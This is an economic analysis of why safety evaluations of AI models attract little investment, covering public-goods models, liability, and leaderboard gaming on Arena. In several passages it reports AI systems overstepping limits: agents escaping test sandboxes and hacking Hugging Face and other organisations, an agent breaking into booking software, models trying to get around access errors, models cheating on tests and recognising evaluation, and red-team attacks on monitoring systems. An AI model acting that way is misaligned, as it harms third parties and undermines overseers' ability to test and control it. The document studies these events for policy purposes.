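These shortages make one another worse. An evaluator with more staff can design more tasks, but it can't run them once it reaches its usage limit for the model. Extra computing power is of little use if the model goes on sale in a few days. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from the fact that testing is voluntary. Companies choose whether to give testers access, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

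METR's recent report on risks inside AI companies depended on access that no amount of funding could have replaced. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies use them. One of the main conclusions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

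Some valuable tests are cheap once a company agrees to them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In a separate exercise, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At a salary of $200,000, which is in the range METR paid its technical staff in 2024, three weeks of one person's time costs about $12,000. Preparation, management and computing power would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with METR's budget.

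Other tests have become very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious software flaws that nobody has made public. His team would have to buy information about the flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

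At those prices, buying 41 flaws, the number in ExploitBench, would cost between $2.1 million and $4.1 million, not including the cost of writing grading code. That is a quarter to a half of METR's total spending in 2024. The estimate is rough, because a builder could use fewer flaws or find some itself. Still, the expense explains why builders often choose public flaws despite the risk of contamination.

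The amount of computing power used in an evaluation affects its result as well as its cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) describes a research briefing in which AISI argued that low-budget evaluations can underestimate a model's hacking ability. AISI wanted readers to interpret every estimate of that risk alongside the computing budget behind it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Too small a budget is therefore another possible cause of the misleadingly low scores that Barnett and Thiergart warned about.

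Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder for evaluators to tell how they would behave in ordinary use. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late because a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would reduce the rush before a launch, but developers would have to give outsiders access to unfinished models.

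The testers who spoke to Axios have an interest in asking for more time and money, and their accounts don't show how common each problem is. METR's access to four companies' internal models shows that conditions vary widely. Still, AISI has more money than any other evaluator in the tables above, and its warning about cheap tests is consistent with the testers' accounts.

### Growth in 2026

Promised public and philanthropic funding grew in 2026. The money committed to METR and the extra £120 million for AISI are both large compared with what those organisations had before. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI rose from $8.6 million in 2025 to $26.1 million in 2026, though the largest grant may have to cover several years.

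The American increase is less certain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, through a spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the relevant spending bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

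This growth weakens the simplest version of the underinvestment claim, because public and philanthropic money is filling some of the gap left by private developers. Governments and donors may also be reacting to events. Hürriyet Daily News links the British announcement to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. If funders mostly respond to incidents, their money will tend to come too late to pay for tests that might have prevented them.

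The shortfall may not be shrinking even though budgets have grown, because testing has probably become more expensive and untested models more dangerous. If a thorough hacking test needs three times as much computing power as last year's, an evaluator with three times the money can run only as many tests as before. It is also hard to infer developers' own incentives from a rise in outside funding, since a government may pay for testing because companies have not.

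Donations supplied 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024, and it earned nothing from selling services. METR has since taken on a small contract with the European AI Office, but it turns down AI companies' money to protect its independence, so its lack of sales doesn't prove that developers would refuse to pay. Because METR relies on donations, its budget depends on how much donors worry about AI, regardless of how many developers, customers and governments use its results.

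## Why the builder of a safety test captures little of its value

Economists have a standard explanation for why work like METR's often depends on donations. If a product benefits many people who don't have to pay for it, sales alone won't fund as much of it as society would want. Premise 2 applies this explanation to safety evaluations and adds that their builders capture a smaller share of the value they create than the builders of capability benchmarks do.

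### Public goods, spillovers and externalities

Suppose a developer spends $3 million on a test of whether coding agents delete files the user told them to leave alone, and publishes the tasks and the grading code. Ten developers, including the builder, use the test to fix their agents, and each avoids $500,000 in refunds and repairs. A regulator saves the $2 million it would have spent on its own test. The public avoids losing $8 million worth of data. In total, the $3 million test produces $15 million of benefit.

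A published safety test is a public good. Any number of developers and regulators can use it without using it up, and its builder has no practical way to exclude them.

An externality is an effect of someone's decision on people who had no part in it and who neither pay nor receive payment for it. It can be harmful, as when an agent wipes a stranger's files, or beneficial, in which case it is called a spillover. Here the builder keeps $500,000 of the test's $15 million value, so the spillover is worth $14.5 million. The test's appropriability, α, is the share of its value that the builder keeps, which is 0.5 ÷ 15, or about 0.03.

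At that share the builder loses $2.5 million, so no developer would build the test alone. The ten developers together would gain $5 million from it, and could split the cost at $300,000 each. But if only nine agreed to pay, they would still benefit at $333,000 each, and the tenth would get the test for free, which economists call free-riding. Every developer would like to be the tenth, so such agreements are hard to reach.

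A test can have spillovers without being a public good. If the builder keeps the test to itself, the other nine developers and the regulator get nothing, but the builder's agent still becomes safer for the public. If that agent accounts for a tenth of the public's losses, the total benefit is $1.3 million, of which the builder keeps $500,000. Secrecy raises α from 0.03 to 0.38 but destroys more than 90% of the test's value, so a higher α isn't worth having for its own sake.

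Only part of testing is a public good. Each developer that runs the test needs its own computing power, and the time a tester spends on one model can't be spent on another. But if Apollo Research is right that running a suite of tests is often only about a tenth of its total cost, most of the money goes into building the tests, which others can reuse.

### The model of underinvestment

Esposito and Zhang apply the public-good argument to benchmarks in general. The builder pays for experts, checking and infrastructure, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators, companies deciding which AI to buy, and the public. Their model starts from what a test score can reveal. A model's score, s, is

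s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the quality that the test is supposed to measure, which could be capability, reliability or safety. The term ξ is a systematic error, for example because the model saw the questions in training, and ε is random noise. B is the test's validity. Doubling B halves the noise in the score, although it leaves the systematic error where it was.

A test is valid when its questions are about as hard as the best models can manage and developers haven't trained on them. As models improve, the easier questions stop distinguishing between them, so B falls unless someone pays for harder ones. This happened to ExploitBench within about four months, when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score and the test could no longer measure further improvement.

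A benchmark is a less durable public good than a lighthouse because a developer that trains on its questions makes the test less informative for everyone else. Keeping the questions secret slows this decay but also stops other people from using them.

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement questions become steadily more expensive because few experts can write them. Their data come from micro1, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it recruits and supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15 to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter.

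These wages are evidence about the cost of a good test, not about the share of its value that the builder captures. Esposito and Zhang list the size of α, and whether it varies between fields of evaluation, among the open questions.

The rest of the model yields the shortfall described earlier. The best investment for society maximises V(B) − C(I), but a private builder maximises αV(B) − C(I) and so invests less.

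Some invented numbers show how much earlier. Let the value of validity be 100√B, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before, and let every unit cost 10. The builder then maximises

α · 100√B − 10B.

It stops when the next unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when 50α/√B = 10. This gives √B = 5α, and so

B = 25α².

| Share captured (α) | Validity bought (B) | Cost | Value to society | Net benefit to society | Builder's profit |
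|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 90 | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

In this example, a builder that captures 60% of the value spends 64% less than would be best, but society loses only 16% of the net benefit because the spending the builder leaves out is the least valuable. If the builder captures only 20% of the value, society loses 64% of the net benefit.

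The exact figures depend on using a square root for the value. If the value were 100 times the natural logarithm of B, the builder would choose B = 10α, and one with an α of 0.2 would buy a fifth of the ideal amount instead of a twenty-fifth. Nobody knows the real curve, so the model supports a claim about the direction of the error but not its size.

A builder can also increase its return without helping anyone else. In an extension of the model, Esposito and Zhang let developers spend effort on influencing which questions a benchmark includes, and developers gain more from this effort when scores matter more for sales or regulation. A developer that writes its own safety test could leave out the failures its AI system is prone to. Spending on tests would then rise without making the tests more valid.

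### Whether α is lower for safety

Capability benchmarks are public goods too, so if α is the same for both, the theory does not explain why safety evaluations should be scarcer.

Higher stakes don't explain why safety tests attract less investment. Suppose that safety tests are worth twice as much as capability tests, 200√B instead of 100√B, and that builders of both capture 60%. The builder of the safety test chooses B = 36 and the builder of the capability test chooses 9. Underinvestment does more harm in safety, but the theory predicts more spending on it, the opposite of the reporting gap described earlier.

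The prediction changes if α is lower for safety. At 0.3, the builder of the safety test spends 9, the same as the builder of the capability benchmark. The best level of spending is 100 for safety and 25 for capability, so safety would get 9% of its ideal level and capability 36%. With any α below 0.3, safety would have both less spending and a larger shortfall than capability.

The best reason to expect a lower α is that many of the people a safety test protects aren't customers. A developer can charge programmers for a better coding model, but it can't charge everyone who avoided being hacked because of a safety test. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this market failure.

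Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a minor example. An Australian wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took one from another customer. A test for this behaviour would have protected the customer who lost the place, but the man paying for the agent had less reason to want such a test.

This reason applies much more to some safety evaluations than to others. Deleted files and bad medical advice hurt the user, who can complain or switch products, while help with making a pathogen hurts strangers. So we should expect α, the builder's share of the value, to be lowest for tests of harm to strangers, and perhaps no lower than for capability benchmarks when the likely victim is also the customer.

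Liability law could close the gap by making developers pay for the harm they do to strangers, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion. Even if courts took everything the company had, its owners would lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is $500 million, a tenth of the expected harm (α = 0.1). A $1 billion test that removed this risk would leave society $4 billion better off in expectation, but it would cost the owners $500 million more than it saved them.

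The cap has no effect on small harms, because a large developer could easily compensate one hacked company, but it matters for the disasters that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to anticipate. Capability benchmarks face no equivalent limit, because the owners keep the profit from a better model, however large it is.

Insurance might help, because an insurer that had to cover the damage would want test results before setting a price. But according to EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because the costs could be extremely high and partly because they lack reliable incident data. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market. Safety evaluations could supply some of the missing data, so the shortage of good tests may be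 deterring some of the insurers that would pay for them.

A developer's incentive to test depends on the legal standard as well as its wealth. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its agents caused however careful it had been. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would instead have to show that the developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Ideas about reasonable practice are still forming, and if courts judge a developer by what its competitors do, it gains little legal protection from testing more than they do.

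Rivals benefit from a published safety method in the same way they benefit from a published coding benchmark, so the common argument that safety methods help rivals gives no reason to expect a lower α for safety. The effect on rivals may even be a reason to expect a higher one. A competitor that uses your coding benchmark to improve its model takes some of your customers. Using your safety test may have the same effect, but it also makes the competitor less likely to cause an accident that brings new regulation for the whole industry.

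### What developers get back

Developers still have selfish reasons to test for safety. They run their agents on their own systems, so they are often the first to suffer when one misbehaves. Customers may avoid a product they don't trust. OpenAI also faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm, according to Axios. Many of the alleged victims were presumably users, which fits the expectation that α is higher when harm falls on customers.

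Calo thinks even negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. Some legal changes also increase what a developer can expect to pay. A European directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. In California, a new law prevents companies that develop or use an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that they can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

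Customer trust is harder to turn into money. Buyers can reward a safer model only if they know it is safer, and developers publish few comparable safety results. The revenue from a high capability score may be larger and easier to see. If so, α differs because of marketing as well as spillovers.

### A model of safety spending in a supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, examines how far self-interest can lead companies to invest in safety. It considers a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage an agency's reputation. In the basic version of the analysis, the agencies bear the whole cost of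 such accidents and the provider bears none.

The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm negotiates the fee that it will pay for access.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on making its own version safer.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Each company thinks ahead, so Tsoy solves the problem from the last step backwards.

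Safety spending pays for extra training data. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/N^β, with N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when training is poor, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The firm collects k examples and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to the firm's work than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own. But the provider's examples help every agency, unlike those an agency collects for itself.

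Each firm has a target for N and makes up any shortfall in the provider's contribution. If the target is 150 and the provider's data count for 100, each firm adds 50. If the provider's data count for 120, each firm adds only 30, so the total is still 150. Products become safer only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target.

This target is higher than the one that would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it sell more and take business from the other agencies. The agency counts the business it takes as a gain, but for the industry as a whole it is only a transfer. If m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, a cost reduction is worth

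(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much to the firm as to the industry. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm's target is then about 1.5 times the level that would be best for the industry.

The target can be too high for the industry without being too high for society. In the same example, it falls about 3% short of the level that would maximise profits and consumer benefits together, though closer competition would push it above that level. This measure of benefit also leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

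The provider earns money from safety only through access fees, and in each negotiation it gets only part of the joint gain. If firms pay by subscription, its share equals its bargaining power, φ, which plays the same role as α in Esposito and Zhang's model. As long as the firms are still adding their own data, the provider collects φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much data as would be best for the industry. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, that is a quarter. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but they negotiate separately, after the provider has chosen how much to collect.

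In that situation the provider's underinvestment wastes money, because five agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The chatbots are no less safe, since the agencies fill the gap. Esposito and Zhang describe similar waste among companies that find public benchmarks inadequate and build their own checks, which add nothing to the shared stock of tests. Underinvestment in shared safety evaluations may therefore lead to duplicated private tests, which outsiders can't count, rather than to an absence of tests.

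In the model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety spending doesn't change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability encourages safety spending by making accidents more expensive, but it also cuts the profits that reward such spending. Tsoy finds that the first effect is stronger if training can remove most of the added cost.

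These results concern routine errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where α is probably lowest, so the results offer no reassurance about them. The model also covers spending on safer AI models, not on tests. Tsoy treats red-teaming only as one way to collect training data, and assumes that regulators can enforce a safety standard through perfect audits. Someone would have to build the tests for those audits, so Tsoy is assuming a supply of tests that may not exist.

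### Does one company's accident change everyone's incentives?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The direct victim was another company, so the breach is a clear case of harm to a third party.

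OpenAI's disclosure also had a spillover benefit for Anthropic, which responded by reviewing its own hacking evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported just over a week after the disclosure that Anthropic had examined 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. At that rate, a check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any. Anthropic learned from a rival's accident that a large search was worthwhile, and it paid nothing for that information. It then encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

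An accident like this could raise private spending on safety tests in two ways. It could convince developers that the harm is larger or more likely than they had thought, which increases V, or it could make them expect to pay for more of the harm, which increases α. In the earlier example with an α of 0.2, doubling V raises the builder's spending from 1 to 4, but it also raises the best level from 25 to 100, so the builder still spends only 4% of the best level. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 raises spending less, from 1 to 2.25, but it does more to close the gap, because the best level stays at 25 and spending rises from 4% to 9% of it.

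Under negligence law, one company's accident can raise α for the others. A victim has to show that the developer failed to prevent foreseeable harm, and Independent Tribune explains that this becomes easier to argue as breaches become more frequent. Meta has also reported that one of its models hacked another company during testing. Even a developer that has never had such an accident would now find it harder to argue in court that one was unforeseeable.

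Hugging Face, the direct victim, hasn't used that argument so far. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue, although he worried about attacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable for them. A public interest law group sued OpenAI instead in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

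More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, Axios reported. Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Inquiries take up a company's time and money even if they never lead to a penalty, but they don't by themselves make it pay for the damage.

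The law remains unsettled. The main federal statute against hacking requires intent, and several law firms have pointed out that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program acts without a human. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open question. Insurers are asking whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker under their existing policies, according to *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 2026). Until courts and insurers settle these points, developers can only guess how much α has risen.

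If customers blame an AI agent's mistake on its developer, rivals gain from being able to show that their own agents are safer. But if the mistake makes customers wary of AI agents in general, even careful developers suffer, and their own tests can't fully protect them. Part of the benefit of a developer's testing would then go to its competitors, because preventing mistakes by its own agents also protects their reputations.

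The breach may also have made testing more expensive. OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation. Meta blamed its incident on Irregular, an outside company that runs hacking tests for it, saying a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. Developers and third-party evaluators now have reason to spend more on containment each time they test a dangerous skill. If this raised the cost of each unit of validity from 10 to 15 in the earlier example, α would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to keep the builder's investment in validity the same.

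## What a high capability score is worth to a developer

Premise 3 is that a high capability score earns a developer more than a good safety result does. If so, developers should feature capability scores most prominently in their advertising, pay for the tests that produce them, and gain users when their models score well. There is good evidence that developers advertise these scores and pay for the tests, but much less that a high rank brings in users.

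### What OpenAI advertised when it launched Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published an announcement for customers and a much longer system card. The announcement opens with Astra's scores in mathematics (FrontierMath), abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-3) and hacking (ExploitBench). Many of the safety results appear only in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These are some examples:

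| Result | Astra | Comparison | Where it appears |
|---|---:|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5.1: 87.8% | Announcement |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% | Announcement |
| Unintended outcomes in computer tasks | 2.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 9.5% | Announcement |
| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 19% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | System card only |
| Prompt injections that worked within 15 attempts | 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | System card only |
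| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 | System card only |
| Out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulated hacking tasks | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 with a clearer ban on internet access | System card only |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | Strong human experts: about 31% | System card only |

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent reads. The system card also has results on conversations with users under 18 and on self-harm, and results from Apollo Research's tests for deception. OpenAI's announcement links to the system card, but a customer who reads only the announcement will miss these results.

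The announcement also has score tables, with 34 rows for capability tests and six for what OpenAI calls alignment (whether the model acts as people intend). A competitor's score appears in 26 of the 34 capability rows but in only one of the six alignment rows. Five of the capability rows are hacking tests. If we count those as safety evaluations, competitors' scores appear in 23 of 29 capability rows (79%) and four of 11 safety rows (36%), so the difference is smaller but still large.

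OpenAI published some capability results on which Astra lost. A Claude model scored higher in five of the 26 rows that included a competitor, among them a broad intelligence index, where Claude Fable 5.1 led 65.7 to 61.2. Three of the five were coding tests. OpenAI still called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", although it came first on only half of the six coding tests in the announcement.

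Some of the most striking scores depend on test conditions described in the footnotes. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI used its own test setup, which changes two settings. On the newer version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because the test allowed only 300 turns. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's score about three times as high instead of seven times.

Shorter advertisements must be more selective. The OpenAI community forum post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* cites benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding, science and health, but describes Astra's alignment in general terms, as a better understanding of what users intend. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* introduces the model as a new generation of intelligence for difficult knowledge work and coding.

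Some press coverage had the same priorities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's claimed coding and reasoning lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in its headline, although it also reported the index on which Fable 5.1 was ahead. Astra launched with near-perfect scores, but The Next Web (2026), which listed its gains on several benchmarks, observed that a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI) had taken most of the attention.

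### Paying for a mathematics test

FrontierMath, the first benchmark in the Astra announcement, exists partly because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI, which built the test, lists its development as a project for OpenAI in 2024/25. In 2026, OpenAI commissioned an audit of the test's data and a tool to verify answers to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a related project. Epoch AI doesn't disclose the amounts but aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do.

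Philanthropists contributed too. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, and later that year Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of the open-problems project.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which its competitors can also use. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on it in 2026, and OpenAI's own announcement includes scores for three Claude models. In the terms of Esposito and Zhang's model, OpenAI captured only part of the test's value but evidently thought that part was worth the price.

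Competitors' use of the test may even have made it more valuable to OpenAI. People who don't know the test learn little from a score of 97.6%, but they can easily understand a lead of almost ten percentage points over Claude Fable 5.1. A lead is also more persuasive on an outside organisation's test than on the winner's own, although OpenAI's payments weaken that advantage.

Advertising may not have been OpenAI's only motive. A hard mathematics test also helps a developer choose between versions of a model during training. Safety evaluations can help in the same way, and OpenAI builds many of its own. But most of them have no scores from competitors, so OpenAI can use those only to show that Astra is better than earlier OpenAI models.

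### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

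Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a mediocre model would look good if it mostly faced weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives every AI model a rating, R. On the scale that Arena uses, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one.

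A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, not counting ties. With a five-point lead it should win 50.7%, an advantage few users would notice. But a five-point lead can be enough to put a model in first place, which its developer can advertise.

The votes measure what people like, which isn't always correct or safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request will probably lose to one that answers it, unless the voter approves of the refusal.

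In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks, much like third-party evaluators that developers pay.

The Next Web reported that the service's annualized revenue had reached $30 million by December. By June 2026 it was $100 million. Customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing, so Arena can't count on this revenue recurring, and a few large orders could inflate the figure.

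A rate of $100 million a year is about $8.3 million a month, slightly more than METR spent in all of 2024. METR doesn't sell to developers, but the comparison shows that a test builder can earn part of what a test is worth by giving away the ranking and selling the detail behind it.

Not all of Arena's revenue reflects the publicity value of a ranking. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Mercor and Scale AI, which supply human feedback that developers use to refine their models. A developer might pay Arena to find out why users dislike its answers even if Arena published no ranking. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models, which suggests they think people care about the rankings.

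### Choosing the best of 27

First place brings publicity, so developers have a reason to improve their rank without building a better model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

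This can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's rating includes some luck, because a different set of visitors with different requests would have voted differently. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n versions will on average score above its true level by

- 0.85σ for three versions,
- 1.54σ for ten,
- 2.00σ for 27.

Suppose each version has 1,000 contests against evenly matched opponents. The standard deviation of its rating is then about 11 points, so the highest-rated of the 27 will on average appear 22 points better than it is. That corresponds to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%, which could be enough to pass several close competitors.

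In practice, the versions probably differ in quality, so choosing the best is partly ordinary product development. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner will score about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead will reflect better quality. New votes after release would remove the other half, but by then the developer would already have had its launch-day publicity.

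Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Arena's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they trained models on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

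They interpret this as evidence that developers can learn to do well on Arena without making generally better models. The data may instead teach a model what people want from a chatbot, which would also benefit users elsewhere. A gain on ArenaHard fits either explanation, because its requests come from the same kind of user as Arena's.

Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the favoured developers and had entered its own models in Arena. The team disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than they expected. They recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

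Arena disputed the study, replying that letting one developer submit more models than another wasn't unfair because all were welcome to submit them. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense, because the public can't try them. The first reply addresses fairness between developers, but if every developer tested 27 versions, each developer's best score would still be too high. Arena could address the second concern by publishing the scores of all a model's private versions after the model is released.

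### The winner's curse

Luck can inflate the top score even when each developer submits only one model, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 14 benchmarks. "SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the usual term for a record score.

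One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, which had scores for 173 models on 500 tasks. The team estimated the effect of luck as follows:

1. They drew about 270 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. They ranked the models on those tasks alone and compared the new winner's score with its score on all 500.
3. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the difference.
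4. They reduced the average to allow for the fact that 500 tasks leave less room for luck than 270.

The two leading models tied at 79.2%. Subtracting an estimated 0.9 percentage points for luck gives an adjusted score of 78.3%. When the team redrew the tasks, the two leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4% of the time. The team put 13 models in a top group whose members the test could not reliably tell apart.

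On the other benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. A check of the method used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to measure how good it was. The winner's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the adjustment cut the error to 0.73.

Developers set 13 new records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Seven of those records beat the previous one by less than 0.9 points, so a developer could have announced a new state of the art through luck, without having a better model. Some of the seven may still reflect better models, because the previous record probably benefited from luck too, and the two errors partly cancel out when we subtract one score from the other.

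A private test set would not solve the problem, because luck affects scores on secret questions as much as on published ones. Adding tasks would help, but slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500. The benchmark's builder would have to pay for the extra 1,500, and they would make the winning score less impressive.

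### Whether a higher rank brings more users

A better model would attract users even if nobody published a ranking. To show that rank itself brings in business, we would need to separate its effect from the effects of quality, price and reputation. Most of the available evidence is about usage, which is only loosely related to developers' revenue.

The best evidence that high scores attract users comes from open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of them. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena in December 2024, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

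Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in use, because people choose the best model by default. The order of events fits this explanation. But people may have found out which model was best by trying it or asking colleagues, in which case they would have known without the Arena rank.

Other figures in the same report suggest that rank matters less. About three quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are cheap to run but rarely compete for first place. Alibaba's Qwen family owed much of its lead to these small models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was one of the most successful releases for its size, with about 20 times as many downloads after 180 days as the tenth most downloaded model in its class, even though the best American open models ranked below the best Chinese ones on Arena at the time.

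Llama 4 is often cited as proof that a high rank can be worthless. Meta launched it in April 2025 with a second-place Arena score, but that score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from a peak of 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

OpenRouter's data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that none of Meta's models was in the top ten. Llama models still had 476 million total downloads in March 2026, the second-highest number. Meta's share peaked three months before Llama 4 came out, and DeepSeek's models had as much as 75.6% of use by June. Meta may therefore have lost many of these users to DeepSeek regardless of Llama 4's rank.

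Llama 4 is also weak evidence of what a high rank is worth, because users could not get the model that earned it. The case does suggest that a high score isn't enough to keep users who find a model worse than advertised.

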